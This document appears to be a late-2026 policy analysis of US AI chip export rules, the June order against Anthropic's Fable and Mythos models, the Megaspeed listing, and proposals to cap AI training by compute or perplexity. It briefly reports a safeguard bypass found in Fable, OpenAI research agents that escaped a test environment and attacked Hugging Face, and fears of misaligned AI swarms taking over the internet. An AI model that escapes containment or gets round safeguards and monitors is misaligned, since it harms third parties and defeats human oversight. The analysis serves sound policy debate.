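Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so exporters need a licence to sell it to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. Five weeks later, BIS issued a rule that keeps the licence requirement but allows case-by-case review of applications for chips within set limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, including the H200.

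The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The applicant also has to certify several things:

- The sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The total TPP of that product sent to China will be no more than half the total shipped to American customers since its launch.
- No military or intelligence user will receive the chips or have remote access to them.
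- The buyer screens its own customers, and the applicant has given BIS a list of any remote users from China and seven other places.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to any party it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. This is a narrower version of the control on model weights that the government dropped in May 2025.

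Under the volume limit, Nvidia could send 500,000 H200s to China if it had shipped a million to American customers. Their combined TPP would be about 7.9 billion, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years. Based on ChinaTalk's figures for November 2026, these chips would add about 14% to the computing power that Chinese companies can use for advanced training. If a year of progress at the frontier is equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, the extra chips would bring Chinese labs about three weeks closer to the frontier. BIS included no such estimate in the rule.

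The limit depends on American sales, so it protects American customers' supply more than it restricts what China can train. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. In 2022 Jake Sullivan had a much more ambitious goal, the largest lead possible.

#### The arguments and the payment

President Trump defended the sales mainly on economic grounds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying they would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. BIS also argued that sales would keep Chinese customers tied to American technology.

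Many members of Congress think the controls are too weak. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. BIS's earlier argument about military-civil fusion is also a reason to oppose the sales. The January rule relies on exporters to certify that no military user will get the chips, and BIS did not explain why their certification is now enough.

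The rule does not mention the 25% payment, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that the US government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. The testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States before they go to China, so the government can collect the tariff. The payment does not reduce the security risk, because it does not make the chips any less useful to a Chinese lab. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

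Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China gets a case-by-case review, but one that wants them for a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial. This is hard to justify on security grounds, since the United States can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

Sales also depended on Beijing, which told companies to hold off buying the chip. By November, American policy was unclear too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China "should not receive any Nvidia chips above A100s", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. The H200 has more than three times the A100's TPP, so BIS's rule allows sales that Bessent thought Trump had ruled out.

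### The June order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the order was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

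The order named two models, both from Anthropic, and did not refer to training compute, parameters or test scores. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

#### Competing explanations

Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government acted after a trusted partner, identified by CNN as Amazon, found a way around those safeguards. The government believed this could give ordinary users the cyber capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for a small group. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other public models had similar weaknesses. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

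Officials gave reporters other explanations. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that Fable had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

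Each explanation points to a different remedy. If the flaw was the problem, Anthropic needed to fix it. If the government's defences were the problem, Anthropic could only wait. If officials had lost trust in the company, it needed to promise to behave differently. Because Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

Rivalry with China may have partly motivated the order. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials suspected Chinese organisations might use American models to attack critical infrastructure. But the order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency. Transformer argues that the government wanted to stop the release for everyone and used export law because Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down. This explains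 the order's breadth better than concern about China does, but it doesn't prove that officials intended a complete shutdown.

#### The withdrawal and GPT-5.6

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations from 28 June, then lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Indian Express (2026) quotes the conditions from a letter by Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models.

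These promises are broad, and Lutnick did not tie them to a test result that anyone could check. He wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The public could not tell from this whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw, the government had improved its defences or officials had decided the risk was acceptable.

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI delayed the wider release but said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Although this was a request, OpenAI had just seen another company face consequences for refusing one.

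### The delay over Megaspeed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also restrict exports to a particular company by putting it on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send it American goods that might not otherwise require one. The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. According to BIS, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A single department can therefore block a removal, but it can't formally block an addition that most of the others support.

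In 2024, American investigators began looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had diverted chips to China. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce Department agents inspected it with Singapore police. Commerce did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

Megaspeed denies breaking any rules and says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* notes that none of the three has publicly confirmed this.

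Ten days before the listing, Bessent said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all supported it. "Commerce…has the pen," he said. The first three can sit on the committee. If the Treasury had a vote, the three would have had a three-to-two majority even if Commerce and Energy had opposed the listing. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had only two of four votes. A department that disagrees with the committee's decision can take it to more senior officials and finally to the president, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Either the departments never forced a vote, or Commerce's role as chair gave it more power than the voting rule suggests.

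#### Trade and the timing

According to an Axios report cited by IBTimes UK, White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce to act since the autumn of 2025. People familiar with the discussions said Lutnick resisted because he feared that acting would escalate trade tensions with China. Commerce denied a report that Bessent had asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. On 16 November, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it."

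Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that the government had also held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. A pause of more than a year in all listings suggests a wider policy of avoiding trouble with Beijing, not just doubts about the evidence against Megaspeed.

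Megaspeed had known since at least June 2025 that investigators were interested in it, so Commerce would have had a weak argument that a listing would warn a suspect and disrupt a criminal investigation. The delay may have done less harm than critics imply because Nvidia had already stopped supplying the company, though Megaspeed could have tried to buy chips from other suppliers.

Commerce finally listed Megaspeed and six linked companies, citing the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that applications to supply any of the seven will face a presumption of denial. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed. Alibaba plans to challenge the listing and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary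 and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the listing of Megaspeed will do little. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his complaint that BIS did not apply its foreign direct product rule to the company, which might therefore still get chips made abroad, as Nvidia's are. But under the November rule on data centres, suppliers already need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. If McGuire is right about the omission, its main effect may be that some applications for those licences get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

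### China's review of the Manus sale

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. The next month China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. China later blocked the purchase.

Foreigners could already use Manus's agent, so the sale would have changed who controlled the technology without giving the public abroad a new tool. Fear of misuse is therefore a weak explanation for blocking the sale. A stronger explanation is a wish to keep the company's code and engineers from an American rival, which also fits China's draft export rules of October 2026. Those rules restrict transfers of technology more than foreigners' use of it.

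The American order against Anthropic and the Chinese review of Manus show how far export law can reach. Lutnick used it to stop people from using a model inside the United States, and Beijing used it to stop the sale of a company based in Singapore.

### How much discretion officials need

Transformer calls the June order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. That complaint does not apply to the H200 rule, for which BIS published two performance limits and a long list of conditions. But trade influenced that decision too. Companies can learn how to apply from published criteria, but those criteria can still result from a commercial bargain.

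American export law allows officials to consider foreign policy as well as national security, so avoiding a quarrel with Beijing can be a legitimate reason to delay a listing. But leaving that reason unstated does harm. If the government found Megaspeed dangerous but put the trade truce first, saying so would have let Congress debate that choice. Without an explanation, other governments also have good reason to suspect that an American safety measure is really about trade. MacCarthy expects that persuading them to give up Chinese models will be hard when American ones "might vanish overnight".

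Officials have two good arguments for discretion. They may need to act within hours if a released model turns out to be dangerous, but the ordinary licensing process allows 90 days. They may also be unable to reveal their evidence without exposing an intelligence source or helping attackers exploit a flaw. Both arguments apply to the first days of the Anthropic order. They apply much less to the H200 decision, which was not an emergency, and to Megaspeed, where the complaint was that the government had been too slow.

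Officials withheld more in June than secrecy required, even in an emergency. They could have kept the details of the flaw secret and still said which capability worried them, what level of protection they required and when they would review the order. Transformer notes that Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The dispute is therefore mainly about how officials use that power.

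In mid-July 2026, a formal American review of models before release was still a proposal. MacCarthy wants a neutral technical body to set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors to test every model against them. He sees the same general approach in the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill. American websites that distribute open-weight models would have to check that foreign ones had passed, so the tests would also apply to Chinese developers. China already reviews AI systems before release to control their output, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt that process to safety.

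Such a system would have given Anthropic a standard to meet before releasing Fable. The dispute might still have happened, because testers can miss a flaw that someone finds after release. The government would still need the power to suspend a model quickly, and a deadline for explaining why.

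## Proposals for a ceiling on training

Officials judge chip sales and model releases case by case. A ceiling on training would replace much of that judgement with a ban on every training run above a set size. In 2025 several groups of researchers proposed ceilings in FLOP that differ by a factor of a thousand. In late 2026 leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that a developer could exceed once it had good enough safeguards.

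### Ceilings in FLOP

The idea of a limit became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did so. The letter gave no compute figure, but training GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten found compute limits in four later plans for international agreements. Three are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The fourth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), describes a worldwide "pause button" that would temporarily stop training above a limit.

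| Proposal | Cap on a training run | Cap on post-training | Cap on cluster speed | Lower level, where licensing or monitoring starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | None | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | None, but a licence for changes that add capability | 10^19 FLOP/s | Licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
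| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^20 FLOP/s | Licence from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it as an initial ceiling often mentioned in regulatory proposals, and say that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a ban. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the group probably had a ban in mind.

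Miotti and Aguirre both set the total at 10^27 FLOP, but Miotti's plan is much stricter because its speed limit is lower. Its limit of 10^19 FLOP/s is the 16-bit peak of about 10,000 H100s, fewer than the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months and would need eight years to reach the total. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, so a developer could reach the total in under ten months.

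Scher's separate cap on post-training deals with models that already exist. Anyone can download Llama, which used 38 times the compute that Scher would allow for training a new model. Without the post-training cap, a developer could use reinforcement learning to make such a model far more capable. The EU's rule for modified models applies once the modification uses a third of the original model's training compute, which for Llama is about 130 times Scher's post-training cap.

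#### Why the figures differ a thousandfold

The table below shows the compute of four well-known models divided by each proposed cap. The figure for Grok 4 is a rough outside estimate, and the one for DeepSeek covers only pre-training.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of 10^24 | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
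| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 38 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 | 50 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A cap of 10^27 would have allowed all four models. In 2025 it was a limit on the next generation, although a training run would have reached it by early 2026 if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year after Grok 4. A cap of 10^25 would have allowed only DeepSeek's model, and a cap of 10^24 none of them. The closer people think existing models are to being dangerous, the lower the cap they will choose.

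A lower cap would also stay effective for longer as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve in just under four years what takes 10^27 today. Yet a cap of 10^24 FLOP would not take developers back to GPT-4. Even with a threefold yearly gain, 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve as much as about 6 × 10^25 did in March 2023, which is nearly three times what GPT-4 used.

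Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to keep revising the limit on training compute. The panel would run broad tests of ability on new models. If a new model matched the previous best with half the compute, a cap of 10^25 FLOP might fall to 5 × 10^24. The panel would also leave a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

### Limits that safeguards can lift

The proposals of 2026 followed a serious failure in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

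*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of AIs could take over much of the internet, and he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development.

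Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from studying the models. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk.

The September essay gave no threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government-approved bodies would test the models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that officials could stop the release and internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

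Two of Amodei's principles would directly slow development. Under the first, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Under the second, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Congress could either limit the computing power that companies devote to increasing capability or forbid training and deployment above a given level of capability unless the company had matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the latter and would let an agency set the levels.

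Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Smaller research runs continued. The company will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving capabilities.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as under Amodei's proposed law, would add 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra time Amodei wants, so the law is much more serious than the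 experiment. Both totals are upper limits, because a company could keep using older models to improve its next one during each wait.

The Institute for Progress has a related plan, in which resources would begin to shift once automated AI research passes a threshold. That would require an agreed way to measure the share of research that AI systems are doing.

### Perplexity as a measure of progress

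On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit and on "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026). The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before exceeding it, developers might have to build a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki wants to act soon because AI could help find fundamentally better training methods as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

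Before each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had picked among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

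*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the log-perplexities OpenAI measured on its internal code. The other columns are calculated from these values, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
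| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The last row is an extrapolation, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that it is not the proposed ceiling. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki gave no starting value or date for the ceiling.

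Unlike a FLOP cap, a perplexity limit does not weaken as algorithms improve, because it still applies when a better algorithm lets a model reach a lower perplexity with the same compute. A developer can also forecast perplexity from smaller runs and stop a large run when it reaches the limit.

#### Why laboratories can't easily compare scores

Perplexity depends on the text the model has to predict. Computer code is often more predictable than a novel, and no other company has OpenAI's internal code. If OpenAI shared its test files, a rival could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would no longer mean much. Perplexity also depends on the training data, since a model trained mostly on code will do well on a code test without being better at biology.

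The way a model splits text into tokens also changes its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 200,000 (the sum of −ln p over all tokens). If one splits the file into 250,000 tokens and the other into 200,000 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open mathematics problems. Laboratories could correct for it by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. An independent body could also hold a secret set of test files.

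A common test would still leave other weaknesses. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity. A developer could also stay within the limit by leaving text like the test files out of its training data. Perplexity would be a better guide to pre-training than compute is, but it would not capture much of the capability that developers add afterwards.

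On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adopted perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI also wants a limit on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, even if researchers learn to align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something they can't understand. That limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. No perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence, so the limit would need another measure. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

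### A fixed number or a condition

A FLOP ceiling is simpler than a test of safeguards. A developer knows in advance whether its run is allowed, and it can't ask for an exception by arguing that its model is safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests may miss unforeseen kinds of failure. Advanced AI has no long record of past failures like the ones aviation regulators can use to estimate risks.

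A ceiling on training also applies before anyone has a model to misuse. Holland & Knight reports that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran an internal OpenAI research model, so a safety check at public release would have come too late. Amodei's plan addresses this by requiring assessments before training and internal use.

A FLOP ceiling applies equally to careful and reckless developers. A company that learns to monitor its models reliably still can't exceed the ceiling, so the rule gives it no reason to do that work. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favor regulating large developers rather than individual models. They point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software. A developer at the ceiling could spend its money on building such systems, or on more computing power to run them.

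With a conditional ceiling, somebody has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI accepts that this "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". A company that has spent billions on its next model will want to conclude that they are. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that risk reports and audits will stop a company that wants to get around them, and thinks the labs are giving evaluators less access than they promised. Money can also compromise evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

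The plans by Miotti and Aguirre combine the two approaches. A developer needs a licence for a run of 10^25 FLOP or for a fast enough cluster, and no run may exceed 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 would have needed a licence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training stayed just below 10^25 FLOP, but its cluster would have needed a licence under Miotti's plan, because the run would have taken more than three years at the plan's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s. This combination seems better than a number or a condition alone. Regulators can use compute to find the runs that need permission and base their decision on safeguards, while the ceiling limits the damage from dangers their tests miss. The ceiling would still need regular revision, and regulators would have to resist pressure to raise it whenever a large company came close.

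### What people would lose

Any effective limit would delay some benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would lead to many more deaths. OpenAI expects more capable models to also help defend against cyberattacks.

Supporters of a ceiling can answer that a delay would only postpone cures, while people might never recover from losing control of AI. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a disaster is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, and nobody has good estimates of either. The benefits lost would also differ greatly between the proposals. Scher's cap would rule out new general-purpose models anywhere near the size of today's best, including harmless ones. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would not stop a company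 from selling a new model or using it for medical research.

A ceiling would also affect companies unequally. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from new competitors. This is a stronger objection to audits and embedded evaluators than to a fixed ceiling, since a start-up with a small model would not have to do anything to comply with a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A fixed ceiling could help smaller developers catch up, because the leaders could not train beyond it.

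### Agreements between competitors

OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. In the United States, however, competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

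Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If the agreement's only purpose was to slow production, the court would probably reject a safety justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each chose its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research partial protection.

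The antitrust risk therefore varies between the proposals. Anthropic can delay its own model or admit evaluators without an agreement with a rival, and OpenAI can publish its own perplexity scores. A promise by several companies not to pass a common perplexity limit is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some coordination might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. But he also urged companies to set standards together while they waited for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

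A limit set by Congress would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. It would also bind companies that refused to join such an agreement. The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections made such a law more likely, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development and could veto it.

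## Whether a cap on one side helps the other

If Congress set a ceiling on training, it would bind every American developer and no Chinese one. The usual objection to a one-sided cap of this kind has three premises:

1. China would not slow down when the United States did.
2. Chinese developers could reach the frontier and pass it without American models to follow.
3. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the cap prevents.

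If all three claims are true, the cap makes the world more dangerous. The argument fails if any of them is false, though a cap might still be a bad idea for other reasons.

American officials tend to assert that slowing AI development would help China, without defending the premises. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge to China if it had a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI labs accountable for what they build, but also to stay ahead.

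Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument but still wants to slow down. In a passage from his September essay that Qian quotes, he writes that the American lead limits how far democracies can pace themselves, because beyond that point unpaced Chinese projects "will pull ahead". By his reasoning, the United States could slow down alone by seven months, using Epoch AI's average for the lead, or about nine, using ChinaTalk's estimate. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. The United States couldn't take that much time alone unless it first widened its lead, and he calls for tighter chip controls as well as pacing.

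### Whether China would keep going

No government has yet slowed its own AI developers and watched what a rival did, so the evidence here comes mostly from game theory.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Only racing is stable when this risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

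Even under the pacing strategy, the firm that is behind always races. The leader gets ahead of safety research by a distance it chooses, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both slow to the speed of safety research. If states behave like this, opponents of a cap are right that China would not slow down while it was behind. But it would stop racing after drawing level if Beijing considered the danger serious enough.

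*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A player that expects its rival to go ahead has little reason to hold back, because a disaster would strike everyone, including players that held back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have more reason to hold back because they can watch each other, and a firm that pauses can start again if its rival doesn't follow. Their model better fits the competition so far, since labs have released a series of models over several years. It would fit less well if one training run could decide the competition.

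A country that is behind may also take more risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause. It distinguishes a frontrunner, which may pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. A small American slowdown might therefore encourage Chinese labs to hurry if it gave them a chance to catch up.

### Whether Chinese developers could get ahead alone

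Reports from late 2026 suggest that Chinese labs depend heavily on American models and chips. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Reuters reported, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times), that American safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay and that the new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Both accounts come from anonymous sources.

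The two American measures affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the defences against distillation will hurt sooner, because Chinese labs use the outputs of American models in the later training that improves an existing model. A lab that loses its rented chips has trouble doing the large pre-training runs needed for its next flagship model.

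Rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress estimates in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing both would cut China's supply by almost half, but it is unlikely to lose all of either soon. China's large technology companies probably have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may be able to rent computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

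Producing chips domestically is a slower remedy. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

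Chinese labs dispute that their progress depends so much on others' work. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture, not from distillation. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

It is much harder to keep up with a moving frontier than to pass one that has stopped. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot show that Chinese labs would struggle to keep up without help. But if an American cap held the frontier in place, they would need only time and chips to pass it. ChinaTalk estimates that without anything to copy they would be 13 to 14 months behind, which implies that they would still reach the cap eventually.

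### What a slowdown costs in months

The effect of an American slowdown depends heavily on its form. Start with the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of 13 months before distillation. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so the leader would have to halve its computing power four times to lose the whole advantage. Each halving therefore costs

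13 / 4 = 3.25 months

The last column of the table assumes that distillation always recovers half the lead, as the institute estimates it does now.

| Computing power that American labs keep for development | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead before distillation | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
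| An eighth | 2-fold | 3.25 months | 1.6 months |
| A sixteenth | None | 0 | 0 |

If distillation instead recovered 6.5 months whatever the size of the lead, American labs would lose their whole lead by cutting their computing power to a quarter. But a lab has less to gain from copying a model that is only slightly better than its own, so the benefit probably shrinks as the lead shrinks, though nobody has measured how fast.

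A proportional cut in computing power causes a delay that doesn't grow over time. Labs that halve their computing power and then let it grow at the old rate reach each new level of capability 3.25 months late.

Under a fixed ceiling, the loss keeps growing. The largest released Chinese model used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest Chinese run grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a ceiling C after

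ln(C / (2 × 10^25)) / ln g years

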